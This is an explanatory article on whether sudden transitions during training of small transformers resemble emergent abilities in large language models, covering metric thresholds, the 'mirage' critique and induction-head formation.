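# Do sudden transitions in small transformers resemble emergent abilities in large language models?

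## The two kinds of sudden change being compared

Transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and nearly every other large language model, sometimes acquire a skill abruptly. Researchers have reported this in two settings. The first is in toy transformers, which have a few layers and are trained from scratch on one simple and usually artificial task. In abrupt learning, a toy transformer makes almost no visible progress for a long stretch of training and then masters the task quickly. The second is in large language models, where an emergent ability is one that appears in a larger model but was absent from every smaller one. A graph of performance against training time in the first case looks much like a graph of performance against model size in the second.

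Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, have a practical reason to compare the two kinds of change. Some fear that a model's capabilities could suddenly grow beyond what safeguards can handle (one version of this fear is called the "sharp left turn"). If a toy transformer faithfully reproduced such a gain, they could study it in advance and with little compute.

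### Some terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, puts the average token at about 0.7 words. The model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The training loss measures how bad these predictions are on the training data. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. Each of the many small steps in training adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), which are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

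Attention heads in a transformer carry information from one token to another. For each position in the text, a head computes a weight for every position up to that point and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to their weights. Much of what a transformer has to learn is which positions to weight heavily.

A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training, which lets researchers test the model as it was then. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random starting weights and, often, the order of its data. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion could have the same effect as choosing new random values for all the weights.

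A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. It is usually a power law, L = a · C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of data, provided that the other resources increase enough too. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the three resources to ingredients in a chemical reaction, where too little of one limits the result. These laws have held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can forecast the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it. Emergent abilities attracted attention because they seemed not to follow this pattern.

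### One model, followed through its training

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, give a clean example of abrupt learning. They train a transformer with one layer and one attention head to compute moving sums. Given 16 numbers between 1 and 16, the model must copy the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 from any sum that is 17 or more. If the input begins 3, 9, 12, the correct output begins 3, 12, 4, because 9 plus 12 is 21, which becomes 4. Every training step uses 256 newly generated sequences, so the model has no fixed set of examples to memorise.

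The loss soon settles at a mediocre value and hardly moves between steps 50 and 150. Then it drops steeply, and accuracy rises sharply at the same time. During the plateau, the model already gets the first output right, which needs only copying, but it fails on the sums and tends to repeat one number.

Gopalani and Hu also tracked the share of the head's attention weight that falls on the numbers needed for each answer. This share rises from near zero to near 0.8 over the run, and a good part of the rise happens while the loss is still flat. The same run therefore looks abrupt in a plot of the loss but gradual in a plot of the attention.

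The plateau is common in such experiments but not universal. Gopalani and Hu found it when training models on running totals, fixed permutations and the addition of numbers with up to four digits. The plateau was very brief when the task was to copy or reverse a sequence, and the loss had no noticeable plateau when the task was to repeat the first input number.

### Many models, each measured once

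In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that such an ability therefore can't be predicted by extending the trend of the smaller models. On a graph of performance against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. A survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, calls this the most widely used definition in the academic literature, though there are others.

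Three-digit addition is the textbook case. Ganguli and colleagues report that every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of such sums right, that the 13-billion model got 8%, and that the 175-billion model got 80%. The original scores bear this out and add some detail. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes and gave each of them 2,000 problems, with fifty solved examples in the prompt. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. These are the scores for five of the eight:

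| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

Memorisation does not seem to explain the result. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. The wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a one, which is a calculation error.

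Most of the gain in three-digit addition comes between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold difference in size with no model from the same family in between. The scores therefore cannot show whether accuracy would climb steadily across that gap or jump somewhere inside it. Wei and colleagues list the ability as emerging at 13 billion parameters, and Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* likens the change at that size to the flip of a switch, but the 13-billion-parameter model still gets more than nine sums in ten wrong. Some critics argue that the all-or-nothing scoring itself creates the jump.

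The threshold for addition can also change. Wei and colleagues say that better training data or methods could make an ability appear at a smaller scale, and this has happened. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters score between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition. The test problems differ from GPT-3's, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but models of about that size in the GPT-3 family could barely add.

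### What lies along the horizontal axis

The toy model's graph has training steps on its horizontal axis, so each point on the curve shows the same model at a different point in training. A drop in that curve is a training-time transition. Something changed inside the network between consecutive checkpoints, and a researcher who saved enough of them can look for the change.

The emergence graph has parameters or computation on its horizontal axis. Each point is a separate model, trained from its own starting weights and usually tested once, at the end of training. A steep rise between these points is a scale-wise jump. The line connecting them does not trace the training of any single network. For example, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model was trained separately from the 175-billion-parameter one and is not an earlier stage of it. Wei and colleagues note that the GPT-3 family is among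 those that use the same number of training examples for every size.

The two kinds of change therefore call for different explanations. For a training-time transition, we need to explain why a network suddenly improved after making little progress. A scale-wise jump is a large difference between two finished networks, and its explanation may not involve a sudden change in the training of either. The larger network might have learned to add slowly and steadily from the first week of training.

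Writers on the subject do not always distinguish the axes. Gopalani and Hu introduce abrupt learning as an instance of emergence with growing "parameters, training data, or training steps", but they cite Wei and colleagues, whose definition covers only model size and training compute. Ganguli and colleagues were more careful, mentioning sudden learning within a single model in a footnote as similar behaviour on a different axis. The amount of training data is another axis, which Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) separate from training time in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*. Earlier experiments on addition had found a jump in accuracy between models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas the transformer in the 2024 paper, which fills in the missing entries of a matrix, improves suddenly from one training step to the next.

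Researchers can study both toy transformers and large models across model sizes or over the course of training. They can train toy transformers in a range of sizes and plot their final scores, or follow a single large model through its checkpoints. Some developers publish these checkpoints, including the makers of the open model families Pythia and OLMo-2. Gopalani and Hu used them to look for symptoms of the toy plateau in real language models. One symptom is that the model's internal representations of different tokens become almost identical, which they measured as a similarity score with a maximum of 1. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the average score fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, to about 0.43 at step 600. Small and large models therefore share this symptom very early in training, but that doesn't explain GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% in addition,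 which occurs between model sizes.

### Three things "resemble" can mean

Two sudden changes may be alike in the shape of their curves, in their cause or in how predictable they are. People who say that transitions in small transformers resemble emergent abilities in large language models have often shown only that the curves have the same shape.

Two curves can show the same sudden jump for different reasons. Suppose a teacher plots one pupil's weekly marks in long division. The pupil scores nothing for five weeks, then gets nearly full marks from the sixth, after finally seeing what to do with the remainder. The head teacher plots the marks of one pupil from each year group and finds nothing up to the fourth year and nearly full marks from the fifth. This second jump occurs because the school teaches long division in the fifth year, and the pupils in that class may all have learned it gradually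 over two terms. Anyone with a copy of the timetable could also have predicted the head teacher's jump, whereas the teacher could hardly have predicted the week in which the pupil would catch on.

Addition allows the same comparison for transformers, since both kinds of sudden curve exist for it. The curves have similar enough shapes, but there is more evidence about the cause in the toy model than in GPT-3. Gopalani and Hu tested a cause directly on the moving-sum task. When they restarted training with the attention weights already at their final values, the plateau nearly disappeared. Giving the model its other finished parts did not have this effect, so learning where to attend was the bottleneck, at least for that task. There is no comparable experiment for GPT-3's scores. The largest GPT-3 model solved 34.2% of three-digit additions with no examples in the prompt, 65.5% with one and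 80.4% with fifty. Part of its success therefore depends on in-context learning, the ability to pick up from the prompt what it is supposed to do, whereas a toy transformer trained only on sums does not have to work out its task.

Berti and colleagues judge emergence by its cause. They argue that an abrupt performance curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the physicists' sense. They look instead for a compact mechanism inside the network that accounts for the ability, and for evidence that interfering with the mechanism changes the behaviour. By their count, researchers have begun to find such evidence for a handful of abilities, while most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested. So for most emergent abilities, nobody can yet say whether the cause is the same as in a small transformer.

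Predictability is harder to compare, because it means predicting when in training the change happens for the toy model, but at what model size the ability appears for large language models. The toy model's change is easier to predict in one respect. Its attention weights start to shift towards the right places before the loss drops, so an observer could see the drop coming. But Gopalani and Hu measure this shift against the correct attention pattern, so the observer has to know the solution already.

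GPT-3's developers misinterpreted flat performance on at least one test. In Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was at fault. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change that the GPT-3 team had suggested.

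Ganguli and colleagues explain that such surprises can coexist with reliable scaling laws, much as a season's average weather is easier to forecast than a particular day's. The loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and any one skill accounts for a tiny part of it. They warn that a harmful ability could also be absent from every small model and appear in a large one, and that studies of such harms in smaller models may not reflect what happens in larger ones.

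## How a score can turn gradual improvement into a jump

GPT-3's addition score gives a point only when every digit of the answer is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many emergent abilities come from this kind of scoring. On their account, larger models get steadily better at producing each token of an answer, and a thresholded metric like this one turns the steady gain into a jump.

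### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that the loss per token in a family of models falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so larger models have a lower loss. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of the correct token:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

This climbs smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that a correct answer has L tokens and that the scorer demands all of them. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

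exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss(N))

The expected number of wrong tokens is only L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. Token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, behaves in roughly this way. For an answer of five tokens, the formulas give:

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
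|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 86% | 0.15 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Longer answers make the curve even steeper. With 20 tokens, a model with p = 0.7 almost never succeeds, while one with p = 0.97 succeeds 54% of the time.

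Multiple-choice accuracy has a different kind of threshold, because a model scores 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the correct option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

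Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.2 has a true exact-match rate of 0.03% on five-token answers, so it will average fewer than one correct answer on a 2,000-question test and appear to lack the ability entirely. If developers also train few large models, as in the GPT-3 family, the graph has no points along the steep part of the curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the tokens of an answer are not independent, and in an appendix that the error rate is not constant. The dependence between tokens is less of a problem, because when a model samples its answer, the chance of producing the correct one is exactly the product of each token's probability given the correct tokens before it. Using one average p for every digit of every question causes more error. Suppose p is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.41 on the other half. The average is 0.70, for which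 the formula predicts 17% exact match, but the model would score 48%. The formula therefore tends to understate the scores of mediocre models, which makes the later rise look sharper than it should.

The derivation also assumes that the loss on the specific task falls smoothly, which scaling laws for the average loss do not guarantee. The algebra proves that a smooth loss can produce a jump in accuracy, but only measurements can show whether GPT-3's loss on addition was smooth.

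### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and LaMDA

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models then available from OpenAI (InstructGPT is GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions). The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved much more gradually.

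With more test questions, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that every model scored above chance even on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. This is the expected pattern if each of an answer's L tokens is independently correct with probability p, since the whole answer is then correct with probability p^L.

Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. The answers 2724 and 9723 are each one edit away from it, but the first is wrong by 7,000 and the second by 1. Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that they use edit distance to show how the outputs change, and that it need not rank answers by usefulness. That is a fair defence of the claim that the outputs changed gradually, but it doesn't prove that the model gradually got better at addition. A model could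 lower its edit distance by learning how many digits an answer should have, or by estimating the leading digit, while still being unable to carry.

Berti and colleagues also object to the logarithmic vertical axis in the plots from the larger test sets. On such an axis, a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same height as a rise from 0.1% to 1%, and for the longer answers accuracy still goes from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model. The original argument can be defended against this objection, since p^L predicts a steep rise on an ordinary axis and the extra questions were meant to show that the small models' accuracy was above zero. The caption's statement that the emergent abilities "evaporate" with better statistics is harder to defend. The two largest models also differ 26-fold in size, an even wider gap than in the original addition scores.

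Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of at least 220 tasks for language models. They found possible emergent abilities under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. To detect a jump, they used an "emergence score", which is the difference between a model family's best and worst results divided by the typical difference between results at neighbouring model sizes. Berti and colleagues say the cutoff was 100 and consider it far too strict, because models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5.

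That objection doesn't apply to a second count, which used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, lead author of the paper that defined the term, had annotated by hand. The abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under just two thresholded metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. The 92% figure would be more persuasive alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, because a widely used metric will show many jumps whatever their cause. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, and that the jumps don't appear under the other metrics.

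"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also suggests that some reported jumps could be flukes, because about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give many chances for one to appear. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, but the product is nearer 90,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, which were available through BIG-Bench. They took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade and applied the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. This is the most direct test outside arithmetic, but Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in it, and say that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump under the original metric either. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in image networks, for instance by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a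 set correctly.

### Jumps that remain after a change of score

Schaeffer has sometimes stated the conclusion more strongly than the paper does. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI quotes him as saying, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." In the paper, he and his colleagues write that large language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages.

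Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what we want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point with the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many useful tasks are like a row of hurdles, because one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can spoil the result. In a 20-step task, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of getting the whole task right from 12% to 82%.

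A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter a great deal to people who use the model or have to guard against it, even though it doesn't require a sudden change in the model. The loss distorts progress in the other direction. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.01% to 0.1% lowers the loss by 2.3, exactly as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, although no user would notice the first improvement.

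Wei's harder objection is that he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth metric could predict the thresholded one. The smooth metric would be valuable if it could. In the original work on emergent abilities, loss on some tasks improved across small models while their accuracy stayed near chance, but the researchers still couldn't use the loss to predict when accuracy would rise.

A later paper from the critics' side partly supports him. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely different scores tracked training compute on each question, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They started with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. On the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, its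 correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they considered only the options on offer and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, that share fell to about 40%. Converting to the Brier score changed little, and converting to accuracy weakened the relationship further.

Predicting a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the correct option from 2% to 4%, but raise that of a tempting wrong one from 1% to 6%. The log-probability of the correct option has improved, yet the model now answers the question incorrectly. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so making a metric continuous does not by itself make it predictable. This weakens the 2023 paper's claim that continuous metrics reveal "smooth,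 continuous, predictable" improvement, at least for individual multiple-choice questions.

Some tasks still show a jump under a more forgiving metric. Berti and colleagues list modular arithmetic, the periodic table, French-to-English translation and transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, a notation for pronunciation. Some of these are weaker evidence than they look. The translation example uses BLEU, a score based on word sequences shared with a reference translation, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show that BLEU is a sharp metric. A three-word translation identical to the reference can score zero because it contains no matching four-word sequence.

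The scoring explanation does not apply to IPA transliteration, because Wei shows a large kink in the loss itself, which is a continuous metric. Berti and colleagues also cite Du et al., who found jumps under the Brier score, and Zhao et al., who trace some jumps to chance differences between training runs.

Other critics attribute the apparent jump to the horizontal axis, which usually shows model size on a logarithmic scale. Wei redrew one of the original graphs on a linear scale, and the rise between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters remained. He accepts that accuracy would probably rise smoothly if enough model sizes in between were tested. But he thinks the rise would still be unpredictable, because nothing in the flat stretch before it indicates that accuracy will improve.

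### The same check on toy models

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo define emergence as a sharp and unpredictable change in a model's outputs as its scale increases. In an appendix they distinguish it from grokking, in which a single network fits its training examples early on and suddenly does well on new ones much later. Their experiments therefore don't test transitions during training. But the same arithmetic applies, because p^L rises sharply whether p grows with model size or with training steps. So whenever a curve jumps in a toy model, we can check whether the loss jumps too.

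Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, built a case where it does not. They trained a linear model, far simpler than any transformer, to imitate another linear model, and counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a cutoff ε. In the simplest version, with one output number, accuracy depends only on the loss:

accuracy = erf(√(ε / (2 × loss)))

Here erf is the error function, a standard curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Accuracy is 25% when the loss is ten times the cutoff ε, 68% when the two are equal and 95% when the loss is a quarter of the cutoff. The loss declines smoothly, and nothing special happens in the model when the loss passes ε.

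The test score rises later than the training score because the loss on the training examples passes the cutoff first. With 0.9 input dimensions per training example, the formulas give a test loss about 380 times the training loss late in training. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is an artifact of how they define accuracy. Showing the same for transformers would require separate evidence, because their accuracy is not a fixed function of their loss.

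The moving-sum transformer from the previous section passes the check. Gopalani and Hu average its accuracy over the 16 output positions, so each correct number earns partial credit and a p^L effect cannot arise. Its loss also drops suddenly, as does the loss of the matrix-completion model in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*. Small transformers show the same sudden drop in loss when they form induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

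In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the check across a range of training budgets. They trained transformers on ten tasks with exact solutions, such as adding 16-bit binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a network. For each budget, they tried many model sizes and training settings and kept the run with the lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training). In six of the ten tasks, this loss barely improved or fell slowly over a range of budgets, then fell rapidly. In four tasks, including addition, it was roughly constant before falling nearly to zero.

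These are jumps between separately trained models, as in GPT-3, but in a continuous metric. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo start by assuming that loss falls smoothly with scale, which is not true for these tasks. Keeping the best of many runs makes it less likely that a few badly chosen settings produced the flat stretch. Naidu and colleagues saw similar drops within single runs. But they suspect that scoring may explain an earlier report of sudden improvement in small transformers that were given more addition examples, because that study measured accuracy.

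Even when the loss drops suddenly, researchers can often find something inside the model that changed gradually. Naidu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read intermediate results from the network's internal activity. Before the loss dropped, the probes could find the carry for early digits of a binary sum. The carry also mattered to the result, since erasing it from a model that had mastered 16-bit addition raised the loss from almost zero to 0.03, while erasing a random direction hardly changed the loss.

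Windows on Theory describes a similar pattern in networks learning parity, where the task is to say whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The error and the loss fall abruptly, but the weights on the relevant bits grow more gradually. The post likens this to the mirage result, in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo removed the jump by changing how they scored a model's outputs. The parity case differs because the loss on the outputs still jumps, and the gradual change is in the weights. That gradual change may explain how the jump came about, but it does not make the jump an illusion.

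### A jump in the words of a small Shakespeare model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim that a transformer with 3.6 million parameters shows a jump like those seen in large language models. They trained one architecture, with five seeds, to predict the next character in a single dataset, Tiny Shakespeare, which has about 1.1 million characters. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters from the model, split them into words and labelled a word correct if it occurred anywhere in the corpus.

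Several statistics changed around steps 230 to 250. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Hong and Hong conclude that these statistics reveal a sudden internal reorganisation, even though the training and validation losses showed no transition. They say that using several continuous and independent measures protects them from the criticism made by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo.

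The whole-word statistics depend on a threshold, because a word counts as correct only if all of its characters together spell something in the corpus. To produce "you", the model has to get three characters right in a row, so a steady rise in the probability of each character can produce a steep rise in the number of complete words. The default method of generating text adds a second threshold, since it always picks the most likely character. A character that becomes the most likely by a fraction of a percent goes from never appearing in that context to always appearing. A smooth loss combined with a sudden change in whole-word statistics is therefore what the scoring explanation predicts.

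The measures are also not independent of one another, because they all come from the same generated text and most use the same labels. To calculate one of them, the index of dispersion, Hong and Hong divide the text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each and divide the variance of these counts by their mean. A value near 1 suggests events scattered at random, and they interpret a value below 1 as a sign of hidden order. During training, the index for correct words falls from about 1 to well below it, while the index for incorrect words rises towards 1. Hong and Hong treat this reversal as a signature of the transition.

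Chance alone would produce the same reversal. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The index is then 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. When a tenth of the words are correct, the two values are 0.9 and 0.1, and when nine-tenths are correct, they are 0.1 and 0.9. The two values swap as the model improves, even if it improves gradually and the text has no hidden order.

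This calculation does not explain the brief irregularities that Hong and Hong report at steps 230 to 250, when the index for correct words temporarily returns to about 1. A real reorganisation could still have caused them. But Hong and Hong did not examine the model's internal activity, and they acknowledge that a different way of generating text might shift the apparent transition. They also use "steps" and "epochs" interchangeably, although an epoch is a full pass through the data and normally contains many steps, so it is unclear how much training came before the change. A better test would track the probability the model gives to each letter of words like "you" across checkpoints. If those probabilities rise steadily through step 250, whole-word scoring is enough to explain the jump.

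## How an attention circuit forms suddenly in a small transformer

Scoring cannot explain the sudden drop in loss when a small transformer forms induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced the drop to a circuit of two attention heads. As far as they knew, this was the first time anyone had explained such a change in a neural network by its mechanism. Later experiments isolated the circuit's parts and showed why it starts forming slowly and then finishes quickly.

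### The circuit, token by token

Take the sequence "red 4 blue 9 red". A natural continuation is 4, because 4 followed "red" the first time. To make this prediction, a transformer uses two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and adds what it finds there:

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
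|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing |
| 2 | 4 | preceded by "red" |
| 3 | blue | preceded by "4" |
| 4 | 9 | preceded by "blue" |
| 5 | red | preceded by "9" |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5 the current token is "red", so the head attends to position 2, which carries the information "preceded by red". It copies the token at that position, 4, and so raises the probability of 4 as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in the training data.

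A standard one-layer transformer can't do this. The weight a head gives to a position depends on how well that position's key, a list of numbers, matches the current position's query, another list. (A third list, the value, holds the information the head copies.) Without the previous-token head, the key at position 2 contains no information about the "red" before it, so the query has nothing to match.

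Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on a string of random tokens that appears twice in a row. In the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and make that token more likely as output (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on memorised word associations.

Real heads only roughly follow this recipe. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised patterns. An exact previous-token pattern preserved 99% of that head's effect on the loss, and the simple matching rule preserved about 65% of the induction head's effect. Allowing matches on two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points.

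### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 language models through training. The small models had one to six layers. Some had only attention heads, and others also had MLP layers, which process each position separately. The full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in every model with more than one layer. With a gap of 0.4, a model typically assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. They reported that the change happened between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, though in the small models it began at around 1 billion.

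Induction heads formed in the same window as a visible bump in the overall loss curve, a short stretch of steeper improvement. Learning a single skill like arithmetic would hardly change this curve, so the bump suggests a widespread change.

In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models were much better after the bump at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A copying circuit should produce both changes.

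One-layer models had no bump and formed no induction heads. That could be due to some other limitation of a single layer, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head blend a position's key with the key of the position before it:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. The key at position 2 in the example can now contain "red" without an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models also improved suddenly, and two-layer models did so earlier than before.

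The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models, a procedure known as ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads. They did no ablations on the full-scale models. This is how they rated their strongest evidence for each claim:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
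| They do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"Medium" seems generous for the last entry, because the data can hardly show how abrupt the change was in a large model. The researchers had 200 checkpoints for each small model but only about 15 for each large one, with the number of training steps doubling between checkpoints. Roughly one of those 15 fell inside the critical window. Olsson and colleagues also point out that the models may have learned at this stage to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time.

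After the bump, their measure of in-context learning was about 0.4 for both tiny models and the 13-billion-parameter one. Yet larger models are far better at learning tasks from examples in the prompt, as GPT-3's addition scores show, so the measure must leave out much of what people usually mean by the term.

### What later work found in larger models

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They found that some heads that copied random tokens in their 13-billion-parameter model also helped with translation or matched lines of text by category. Later work supports a narrower role for induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate. The two groups overlap little, and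 a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples depends more on the function-vector heads.

Induction heads might still be a necessary first stage from which other heads develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by removing the incentive to copy. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the same text, 31.7% of the total.

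This suppressed copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, while the altered model did so 13.3% of the time. A third model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were left out, not how many.

The altered model never went through the sudden change, but it still learned tasks whose answers it couldn't copy, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Averaged over 34 such tasks, it scored 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, and the two models acquired the ability at about the same time. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

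The altered model still formed some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the experiment does not prove that these tasks can be done without them. The main results also come from only one seed per condition. Still, if in-context learning in general began with the sudden change, preventing that change should have done far more damage. Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens using only tokens that copying could not predict. By that measure, even the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement.

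### Holding parts of the circuit in place

In small models, researchers can also intervene while the circuit is forming. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a two-layer, attention-only transformer that a 2018 laptop could train in about seven minutes. Each sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the images, and the model must give its label. With colours in place of the images, a sequence might be "red 4 blue 9 red", and the answer would be 4. The labels are drawn afresh from a set of five for every sequence, so memorising which label goes with which image doesn't help.

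Guessing among all five labels would give 20% accuracy. The model soon reached 50% and plateaued there, with a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). It had learned to restrict its answer to the two labels in the sequence but gave them equal probability. Then the loss fell almost to zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%, just as induction heads formed. The model also performed well on characters it had never seen and on new pairings of labels.

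Singh and colleagues found some induction behaviour in all eight heads of the second layer. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about a percentage point, because the others could together make up for it. But when the researchers kept that head and switched off the other seven, accuracy was still 98%. Removing heads one at a time can therefore greatly understate how much each contributes.

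The same problem may affect the results in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which studies eight small open language models with strong induction heads. In the GPT-2 family, removing the strongest head had a weak or non-significant effect on copying. Backup heads could explain this. Other parts of the network also contribute, since removing the MLP at the same layer did at least as much damage.

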